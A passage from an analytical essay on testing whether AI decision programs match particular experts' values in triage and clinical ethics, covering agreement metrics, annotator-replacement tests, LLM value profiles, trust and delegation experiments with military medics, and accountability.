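| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown his decisions | 0.17 to 0.05 | 0.09 to −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to maximise healthy years | 0.17 to 0.09 | −0.14 to 1.00 | 1.07 |

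The last row shows that a high score on the index can still hide a fall in agreement. An attempt that reduced GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane got the highest score in the study, 1.07, because the model became perfectly consistent. The fall is unsurprising, since Kohane had deliberately chosen a crude rule.

A score of 0 is ambiguous too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0 on a simpler task because it matched Kohane perfectly before and after steering, but a badly aligned model that ignored every example would also get 0. The index is most useful as a reminder to measure a model at both points. Anyone who uses it should publish all four kappas as well as the total.

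### Distance between value profiles

To compare profiles, a developer can treat each one as a point and measure the distance between them. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, describe a triage decision-maker by five scores from 1 to 10:

- willingness to deny or withdraw care
- willingness to depart from policy
- priority given to survivors' quality of life
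- priority given to the success of the mission
- how far the person values some lives above others

The paper presents a design, not a finding about medics. The published data are synthetic approximations of responses from ten people, five of whom had no medical training.

The distance treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on another. Suppose Hall scores (3, 2, 4, 2, 1). One program differs from Hall only in scoring 7 for quality of life, and another differs only in scoring 4 for valuing some lives above others. Both are 3 points from Hall, but Hall would probably object much more to the second program, because it ranks casualties partly by who they are. The developer should therefore publish the separate scores and ask Hall which differences would matter.

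A small distance between profiles also doesn't guarantee similar choices. The program with Hall's weights in the first table still treated the wrong casualty, by Hall's standards, because it misjudged the wounds. Anyone who reports a match should also test the program's choices on cases that weren't used to estimate either profile.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

If the aim is to give each answer as often as the experts do, the developer has to compare two distributions. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is:

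*H*(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If *M* is the average of the distributions *P* and *Q*, the divergence between them is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose experts split 60–40 between two options and a program always picks the first. The average of the two distributions is 80–20, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The experts' distribution has an entropy of 0.971 bits and the program's has zero, so the divergence is 0.722 − 0.971/2, or about 0.24 bits. Because the program always picks the majority's option, no other program could match a randomly chosen expert more often, but its choices are still far from reproducing the distribution of the experts' opinions.

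A program that flips a coin diverges from the same experts by only 0.007 bits, even though it ignores everything about the casualties. A low divergence on evenly divided cases is therefore weak evidence of alignment. The developer should include cases on which the experts mostly agree, such as a 95–5 split, where the coin-flipping program would diverge by about 0.21 bits.

### Leaving one expert out

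To test whether a program falls within the expert range, a developer can leave out one expert, measure how far that expert is from the rest, and compare that distance with the program's. Repeating this for every expert shows what distances are normal. If experts were included in the group they are compared with, they would look closer to it than they really are.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a pass-or-fail test for replacing people who label data with a language model. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases:

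1. Leave out one person.
2. For each case, count how many of the others gave the same answer as the program, and how many gave the same answer as the person left out. Whichever has the higher count wins the case, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of cases that each wins, subtract an allowance from the person's share, and test whether the program's share is significantly larger than what remains.
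4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The program passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a program is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers but 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. If an expert wins 80% of cases, a program that wins 70% can therefore pass, given enough cases. That may be reasonable for labelling restaurant reviews. In triage, the harm from a mistake matters more than the expense of an expert, which is a reason for a much smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider, and suggest that high-stakes fields could require a program to beat more than half the people.

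The test was run on ten datasets with six language models that are now old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a single task. When the models scored photographs of skin lesions, they passed the test on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital should therefore test each kind of judgement it plans to delegate to a model.

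The test has a more serious limitation for contested decisions. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when people choose between distinct answers, a program that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. In the example of the ten medics, that program would always treat the thief first. When Hall is left out, five of the other nine medics agree with both Hall and the program, so the two tie. When Price is left out, six agree with the program and only three with Price. The program never scores lower than any medic, even though it always overrules Price and the three medics who agree with Price.

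### When the experts hardly agree

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require the same people to judge every case. The test repeatedly draws three human answers to each case, replaces one with the program's, and measures how this changes the panel's agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa. By default, the test allows the program to increase disagreement by up to 10%.

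Under this rule, the more the experts disagree, the easier the test is to pass. If their agreement is 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, and the program may reduce agreement by 0.07. A program that answers at random leaves real agreement in only one of the panel's three pairs, which cuts the panel's agreement to about 0.10, so the program fails. But if the experts' agreement is only 0.06, random answers reduce it by about 0.04, well below the allowed 0.094, and the program passes. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a random program never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Researchers who study contested decisions choose cases because experts disagree, so their data will often be close to or below that limit.

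Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. One set of photographs also had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on this set, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where a right answer exists.

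A model can pass overall and still match a minority poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model succeeded, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A hospital could likewise require a pass among both surgeons and nurses, or among both medics who share Hall's view and medics who share Price's, provided that each group has at least three people.

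The other variant also fails a program that makes the panel agree too much. Suppose the experts split 75–25 on every case, with each option the favourite about half the time. Their agreement is 0.25. A program that always sides with the majority raises the panel's agreement to about 0.42, an increase far above the allowed 0.075. The program therefore fails this variant, although it easily passes the ordinary test. The stricter variant is better for a developer who wants to preserve disagreement, but it would also penalise a program for removing the experts' careless mistakes.

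Neither version can detect an error that the program shares with the people. The admissions program at St George's, which reproduced the selectors' prejudice, would probably have done well on all these tests.

### Uncertain ground truth in dermatology

Much of the research on testing programs against disagreeing experts concerns diagnosis, where a right answer exists but nobody is sure of it. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates two sources of doubt about skin conditions. Annotation uncertainty comes from unreliable labels, so more or better annotators can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from limited information. If a photograph doesn't show enough to tell two conditions apart, more opinions about the same photograph won't remove the uncertainty.

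Evaluators who ignore this uncertainty can overestimate how well a program will perform. Suppose that for each of 100 photographs, two dermatologists diagnose eczema and one diagnoses psoriasis, and a program always answers eczema. Scored against the majority label, the program is right every time. But if the votes are a fair guide to the probabilities, its real accuracy is only about 67%. Even a biopsy may not settle the diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that examining skin tissue under a microscope, the usual gold standard, produces only moderate agreement. It also cites research in which the ranking of programs in image-analysis competitions changed depending on who labelled the images and how organisers combined the labels.

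Dermatology also shows how disagreement can flatter a program. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, measured how often the right condition was among the top three guesses. These are the results from one of their two datasets:

| Panel of three dermatologists | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% |
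| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| All disagreed | 63% | 62% |

The AI matched the dermatologists on the ambiguous cases but trailed them by 10 points on the clear ones, where errors are hardest to excuse. In the other dataset, it trailed by 23 points on the clear cases and 11 on the ambiguous ones. An evaluator who used only ambiguous cases would have missed most of the difference.

Evaluators can end up with unusually contested cases by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time, which requires a usable answer from all three. Of 318 suitable cases, 78 qualified. The dermatologists were less confident and had a weaker consensus in those 78 than in the 240 excluded cases, so they probably set an easier standard for the models to match.

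For the thief, the 67% in the eczema example would instead be the share of experts who agree with the program, because there is no hidden condition to identify.

### Fifty clinical dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues applied the expert-range test to values. They used a language model to draft cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended on medical evidence instead of values. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Each case offers two medically reasonable options and a reason the decision can't wait. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment, but several clinicians think such treatment has become disproportionate. The choice is between continuing ventilation and switching to comfort care.

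Each option has a score for each of four values that are standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting for the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to others). The score is 1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The researchers subtracted the second option's scores from the first's and fitted a logit model to the differences to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gives each value.

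To turn the weights, *w*, into percentages that add up to 100, they used

share of value *v* = *e*^(*w*ᵥ/*T*) / Σ *e*^(*w*/*T*)

and set *T* to 0.262, which best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

The 25 US physicians answered each case once, and the 12 language models answered each case ten times in January 2026. The physicians' agreement was 0.244 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, just above the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for their test. The typical case split the physicians roughly 18 to 7, and any two physicians chose the same option in 38% to 82% of cases. The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of its ten attempts at 82% of the cases.

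The researchers next left out one physician at a time and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that physician's profile and the pooled profile of the others. They repeated this on 10,000 resampled panels. The median distance was 0.053, and 95% of distances were below 0.147, which they used as the limit of the physicians' range. Eight of the 12 models fell within that range. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) each gave autonomy a share of 13% or less, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians.

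| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from pooled physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% | 0.141 |

A model can fall inside the range without resembling any particular physician. Claude Opus 4.5 passed, although it gave nonmaleficence 53% and no physician on the panel gave it more than 38%. The test measures only a profile's distance from the centre, so a model can pass even if it differs from the centre in a direction that no physician does. Also comparing each model with its nearest physician would reveal such cases.

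The result also depends on where the edge falls. Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro fell outside it by less than 0.004. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested when it replaced GPT-5.2, was just inside. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 dilemmas, so a hospital can't assume that a profile measured on one version of a model will hold for the next.

Part of the physicians' range probably comes from chance. Each physician's profile rests on only 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 the researchers couldn't rule out equal weights on all four values. Random error pushes such profiles away from the centre and widens the range. Chandak and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which pulls extreme individual results towards the group's average on the assumption that they are partly luck. This narrowed the range, and only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely to be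 inside it than outside. The claim that most models fall within the physicians' range is therefore much less secure than the count of eight out of 12 suggests. Both methods found the same four models furthest out, so that finding is firmer.

The conversion to percentages also mixes a physician's priorities with how consistently the physician follows them. Suppose one physician's weights are 0.4 for autonomy, 0.2 for beneficence and 0.1 for each of the others, which gives autonomy a share of 48%. A colleague who makes the same trade-offs more consistently might have weights twice as large. The formula would then give autonomy a share of 70% for the colleague, and the two would appear to have different values.

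### Checks on the value labels

All these profiles also depend on the labels. If a physician recommends comfort care for the baby, the estimate of their values will depend on whether comfort care is labelled as promoting nonmaleficence or as neutral towards it. Eight physicians therefore labelled the cases again, with two or three physicians per case, without seeing the original labels. They agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the original labels 70% of the time. In 83% of their disagreements, one physician thought an option had no bearing on a value and the other thought it did; they rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or undermined a value.

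With the new labels, about nine in ten pairs of models stayed in the same order when ranked by distance from the physicians. The models' value profiles were less stable, and only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. The claim that GPT-5.2 is further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro is therefore safer than a claim about which value ranks second for either model.

Even this may overstate the stability. The new annotators reached no majority on 142 of the 400 labels, and for those the researchers kept the original label. The eight physicians had also helped to build or approve the cases. In a separate check, deleting 5% of the non-neutral labels at random changed the models' ranking about as much as the new labels had, and deleting 30% changed it considerably more.

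The models' answers depended on the content of the cases. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of answers from three models, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Reversing what a sentence said, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%.

Chandak and colleagues recruited their unpaid volunteers mainly through academic medical centres, so the range describes those 25 people better than it describes US physicians as a whole. A hospital that wants to use the method should build the range from its own staff and ask each person some questions twice to estimate how much of the spread is due to chance.

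### One program for every patient

A program can pass the expert-range test and still change what patients experience, because the test compares it with one doctor, while a hospital may use it in place of many. Suppose 1,000 patients face a decision on which doctors split 60–40. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 600 will receive one recommendation and 400 the other. Two doctors chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time, so a second opinion has a good chance of revealing that the choice is contested. If all 1,000 patients instead consult a program that always gives the majority's recommendation, they will all receive the same one, even if they consult it again.

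A single doctor who always picks the majority's option is also 0.24 bits from the panel's spread, and one who always picks the other option is about 0.40 bits from it. Nobody would criticise either doctor, because each treats only a small share of the patients. The hospital should therefore measure variety across all the advice its patients receive, including from its doctors, instead of testing the program alone.

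Using several models might restore less variety in advice than their estimated priorities suggest. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' estimated priorities differed about as much as the physicians' did, but pairs of models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of the dilemmas, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians.

Some of the variety among doctors isn't worth keeping. If a patient gets surgery because the doctor was tired, or because of who was on duty, a program that treats similar cases the same way is an improvement. Losing variety is more serious when patients want different things. If 400 of the 1,000 would choose the second option once they understood it, a program that follows each patient's priorities should recommend it to those 400. The hospital can check this by comparing each recommendation with what that patient wanted. Checking only the totals isn't enough,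 because a program could match the 60–40 split exactly and still give hundreds of people the wrong advice.

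## Whether measured alignment justifies delegation

Even if a program passes every test a hospital sets for its alignment with a particular person, that person still has to decide whether to let it choose which casualty to treat first. DARPA hypothesized that people delegate more readily to an algorithm that shares their attributes, and researchers in its In the Moment program have tested this on medics using simulated casualties.

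### The experiment with military medics

In an experiment reported in undated slides, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and analysed the answers of 64. Each participant answered triage questions that measured their attributes. The researchers then set one program, the aligned one, to the profile that best matched the participant and another to the profile that matched worst. Participants rated their trust in the decisions of both programs and of a baseline program with no target. They also chose between the aligned program and the baseline for delegation.

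| Measure | Result | DARPA's targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of alignment with trust, one attribute | 0.22 | 0.3, later 0.5 |
| Correlation of alignment with trust, several attributes | 0.23 | 0.3, later 0.5 |
| Choices that favoured the aligned program over the baseline | 85% of 256 | 60%, later 80% or 85% |

The aligned program met DARPA's goal for delegation, but the correlation between alignment and trust, 0.22, fell short of even the earlier target. Alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If alignment and trust both follow bell curves and we pick two ratings at random, the better-aligned program gets the higher one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

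A weak correlation is compatible with a large majority preferring the aligned program. Some medics give everyone high marks, which weakens a correlation across medics but doesn't affect one medic's choice between two programs. The 85% figure also measures how often people preferred the aligned program, not how strongly.

The study's design may exaggerate the effect of alignment, though. Using the best and worst matches widens the range of alignment scores, which normally raises a correlation. The correlation would probably be lower among programs that differed only as much as colleagues on the same shift do. The teams that built the aligned programs also supplied the baseline, and medics may have preferred the aligned program because of some other difference between the two.

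One result does link the choices to alignment itself. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned program by 2.75. For example, a one-unit rise would increase odds of 2 to 1 (a 67% chance) to 5.5 to 1 (85%). The slides don't specify the size of a unit, so it's unclear how impressive this effect is.

### Earlier and weaker results

In SoarTech's first experiment, a 32-person trial, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust, whether the attribute was saving the most lives or survivors' quality of life. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. If each person gave one rating, it would detect a true correlation of 0.22 less than a quarter of the time, although repeated ratings improve those odds.

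For the next study, the team shortened the scenarios, added injury scores and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. Alignment on saving lives then predicted trust and delegation, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. Alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes only after the team rescored the same answers using its calibration group. Although rescoring is a sensible way to develop a measure, it is a poor test because researchers who can try several scoring methods may settle on one that works by luck. A fairer test would apply the new scoring from the start to medics who hadn't taken part before.

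Other positive reports from the programme also date from 2025. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented early work, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference in May. A journal article whose title states its conclusion, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), appeared online on 28 October. Summerville and Leung, who co-wrote the conference paper, are also among the primary researchers on McVay's slides, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

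In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to decide triage cases. Participants then saw a synthetic decision-maker's choices in similar cases and rated their trust in it. When it made the same kind of choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. At that ratio, if half the participants expressed trust in a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65% would express trust in one that agreed.

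The same study showed explanations automatically to some participants, only at the press of a button to others, and not at all to the rest. Compared with the button, automatic explanations made almost no difference to trust, and having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). According to the abstract, explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI. The fitted model doesn't support this, because its interaction terms were far from significant and its estimates were larger for disagreement. Showing an explanation instead of none multiplied the odds by about 1.48 when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant and by 1.11 when it agreed.

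### Measured attributes and actual behaviour

Trust results would mean little if the attribute scores only described how people answer questions at a desk, so McVay and colleagues put participants in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move and act freely. The desktop scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties for priority and how they responded to a threat. The slides don't give effect sizes, so the scores may predict behaviour only weakly. The experiment tested whether a profile describes a medic accurately, but a medic with an accurate profile might still refuse to delegate.

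The British trial of October 2025 repeated much of this design at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", which was actually an AI set to match or oppose their attributes, and said whether they would delegate to it. Dstl's account of 26 March 2026 gives no results, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that analysis was still under way.

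During their trials, neither Dstl nor SoarTech told participants that they were judging an AI. This separates the effect of alignment from people's attitudes to machines, but a medic in the field will know that they are delegating to an AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which people delegated more readily to an AI. The blind trials can't show which reaction would prevail among medics.

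### The option to refuse

McVay's participants had to pick one of two programs, so their choices can't show how many would have preferred to delegate to neither. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, let people refuse to delegate. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed each person three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, the person could go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

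The researchers built the advisers around each person's values. For someone who put kindness above achievement, the fully aligned adviser recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. The decision-aligned adviser also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The reason-aligned adviser recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend over the years means not overextending oneself.

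When choosing whom to ask about a similar dilemma, participants picked the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. They then considered new tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering a hostile comment, with the option to reject all three advisers. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message and 38% about whom to let act for them. Among people who would let an adviser act, none of the three had a detectable advantage.

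This is some evidence against DARPA's hypothesis, because people did not let an adviser act for them just because its values matched theirs. The third of participants with the strongest values, who might gain most from a matched adviser, refused drafting help 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest values.

Still, the study's setting differs considerably from triage. Participants had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks, and a medic with twenty casualties has better reasons to accept help than someone answering a rude comment. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so the adviser meant to oppose someone's decision may sometimes have recommended what that person wanted to do.

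### Trust in whatever agrees

The main objection to all this evidence is that people may trust whatever agrees with them. For example, a medic with a bad habit might rate a program highly because it shares the habit, so the rating would not show that the program's decisions were good.

Smith and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their civilians had no training to help them tell good triage from bad, yet they also trusted the decision-maker more when it chose as they had. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.22 in the two groups, close to the 0.22 among McVay's medics. Park and colleagues' result counts somewhat against the objection, since their participants often chose to consult an adviser that argued for the other option.

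Agreement can be good evidence when there is a right answer. Suppose Price and a program are each right about 80% of clinical questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. But a program that copied all of Price's answers, including the mistakes, would always agree with Price and still be right only 80% of the time. Price therefore learns less from a program's agreement the more closely the program matches Price.

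Trust is a poor guide to quality in other work too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people's trust in delegating to AI, measured before they began, correlated with how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not significantly with whether the finished work was complete or valid. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) warns that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer their decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI will often need to estimate how far people overtrust it and counteract this, but an aligned program that gained more trust without deserving it would increase overtrust.

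The programme replies that alignment comes on top of competence. McVay's slides describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", which suggests that a program should first be medically sound and then choose among acceptable options as a particular expert would. This is a good answer when Hall and Price are both competent and disagree only about blame. But the published trust experiments varied the programs' alignment and not their competence, so they can't show whether alignment makes medics overlook poor medical decisions.

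Researchers could test this by building sound and flawed versions of both an aligned and a misaligned program. The flawed versions would make errors that every expert recognises, such as leaving a severed artery untreated. The table shows two hypothetical patterns of results.

| Program | Willing to delegate, if medics check competence | Willing to delegate, if agreement hides errors |
|---|---|---|
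| Aligned, sound | 85% | 85% |
| Misaligned, sound | 50% | 50% |
| Aligned, flawed | 12% | 60% |
| Misaligned, flawed | 10% | 10% |

The result for the aligned but flawed program would decide whether measured alignment justifies delegation. The experiment should let medics refuse every program and should tell half the medics that they are judging an AI. Clinicians with other profiles should also rate whether each decision was acceptable, since a medic with the same blind spot as the program can't judge that.

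Patients seem to care most about competence. The AI's accuracy mattered more to US adults than any other feature in a survey reported by Healthcare Purchasing News (*Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, 2026). The presence of a clinician made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI.

### Weighing values against accuracy

If alignment is only one consideration, the medic needs a way to weigh it against the others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) considers how closely a program's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions are available to it (its reach). The person may be uncertain about all three.

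They distinguish delegating any decision whatsoever from delegating a known range of decisions. Delegating everything sets an extremely high standard. Even if the program shares Hall's values, Hall must totally trust its estimates. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E(*X* | the program expects *X* to be at least *t*) ≥ *t*

where E is Hall's own expectation. For example, on learning that the program expects at least six casualties to survive, Hall must expect at least six too. If the program's values may differ, Hall must also come to share its preference between every pair of actions after learning what it believes and wants. A single exception is enough to break the rule, because Hall might face exactly that choice and would then regret having delegated.

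The standard is much lower for a known range, because delegating only has to give Hall better results on average. Suppose Hall expects 100 cases and counts a clinical mistake as a loss of 10 points and an order of treatment Hall would reject as a loss of 3. In ordinary cases, Hall makes clinical mistakes 10% of the time. One program makes them 4% of the time, but it chooses an order Hall would reject in every case that involves a conflict of values. Another program matches Hall's values exactly but makes clinical mistakes in 15% of ordinary cases. For simplicity, the example assumes no clinical mistakes in the conflict cases. The table gives the total expected loss.

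| Who decides | 10 conflict cases in 100 | 40 conflict cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 90 | 60 |
| More accurate program, different values | 66 | 144 |
| Less accurate program, Hall's values | 135 | 90 |

With ten conflicts, the more accurate program loses 36 points through clinical mistakes and 30 through differences in values, so Hall should delegate to it. Delegating to it and keeping the decisions are equally good when one case in six involves a conflict, and with 40 conflicts Hall should keep them. Hall should never delegate to the program with Hall's values in this example, although an alignment score would rank it first.

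With 40 conflicts, delegating to the more accurate program would become worthwhile if it could save more than 84 points through actions that Hall can't take, such as monitoring twenty casualties at once. But being able to take more actions can also make things worse. For example, a program that can redirect helicopters might take the only helicopter away from another unit.

The scoring rule that Herrmann and colleagues propose for such comparisons can favour delegation even when it loses money on average. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob is more accurate, because he learns one amount that the box doesn't hold, but he weighs gains and losses differently and charges $50. His choices would earn Alice about $23 on average, so she would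 lose about $27 after paying him. The score still favours delegating to Bob because it credits him for each loss he avoids, and deducting the fee from every outcome makes those losses look bigger. Comparing the average results directly, as in Hall's table, avoids the problem.

The framework also needs numbers that a hospital may not have. Measuring clinical error rates requires cases with known answers, and the 3 points for a rejected order of treatment are Hall's estimate. Price would fill in the table differently, and so would the casualty, who bears the consequences but isn't delegating the decision. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn from experience when to delegate, but add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. In triage, the trials would have to take place in simulation.

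The experiments with medics covered a few attributes in simulated triage. At most, they support delegating a known range of similar cases, and only after someone has measured the program's accuracy on those cases. A medic's preference for the aligned program does not justify letting it decide every case that comes up.

### Responsibility when the medic is absent

Suppose a program with Hall's profile runs at an aid post that Hall has never visited. It ranks the thief first for treatment, and the other casualty dies. Hall answered a few dozen questions months ago, saw neither casualty and had no chance to intervene. Blaming Hall would be unfair, but calling the program "Hall's judgement" encourages people to do so.

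Cohn and colleagues recognise that personal profiles raise questions of accountability. A program that favours one person's reasoning may depart from medical standards, and a profile that strongly favours quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority. They want profiles to complement official doctrine without overriding it, and developers to make decisions traceable from the start. They also suggest that the program's justifications could reduce second-guessing. This benefit is doubtful, because questioning past decisions is one way an army learns that its policy was wrong.

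It seems fairest to divide responsibility according to what each person controlled. The commander or hospital that chose Hall's profile and decided which cases the program could handle should answer for those choices. The developer should answer if the program misread the wounds or didn't follow the profile. A medic at the post should answer for failing to override it only if the medic had the time and information to do so. Hall is responsible for answering the questions honestly, and should be able to refuse or withdraw permission to use the profile.

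The operator should settle this division before the program makes any decisions. Park and colleagues cite research showing that delegation can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave, so a commander who would not order a harsh policy in person might accept it from a program. The operator should also record which version of the profile the program used and who approved it, because Hall's views may have changed since the interview.

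Hall can still review the program's work from a distance. The operator should regularly send Hall a sample of decisions made under Hall's profile, including some that ended badly, and first ask what Hall would have done with the same information. If Hall would have chosen differently in many cases, the operator should stop using the profile, even if its alignment score is high.
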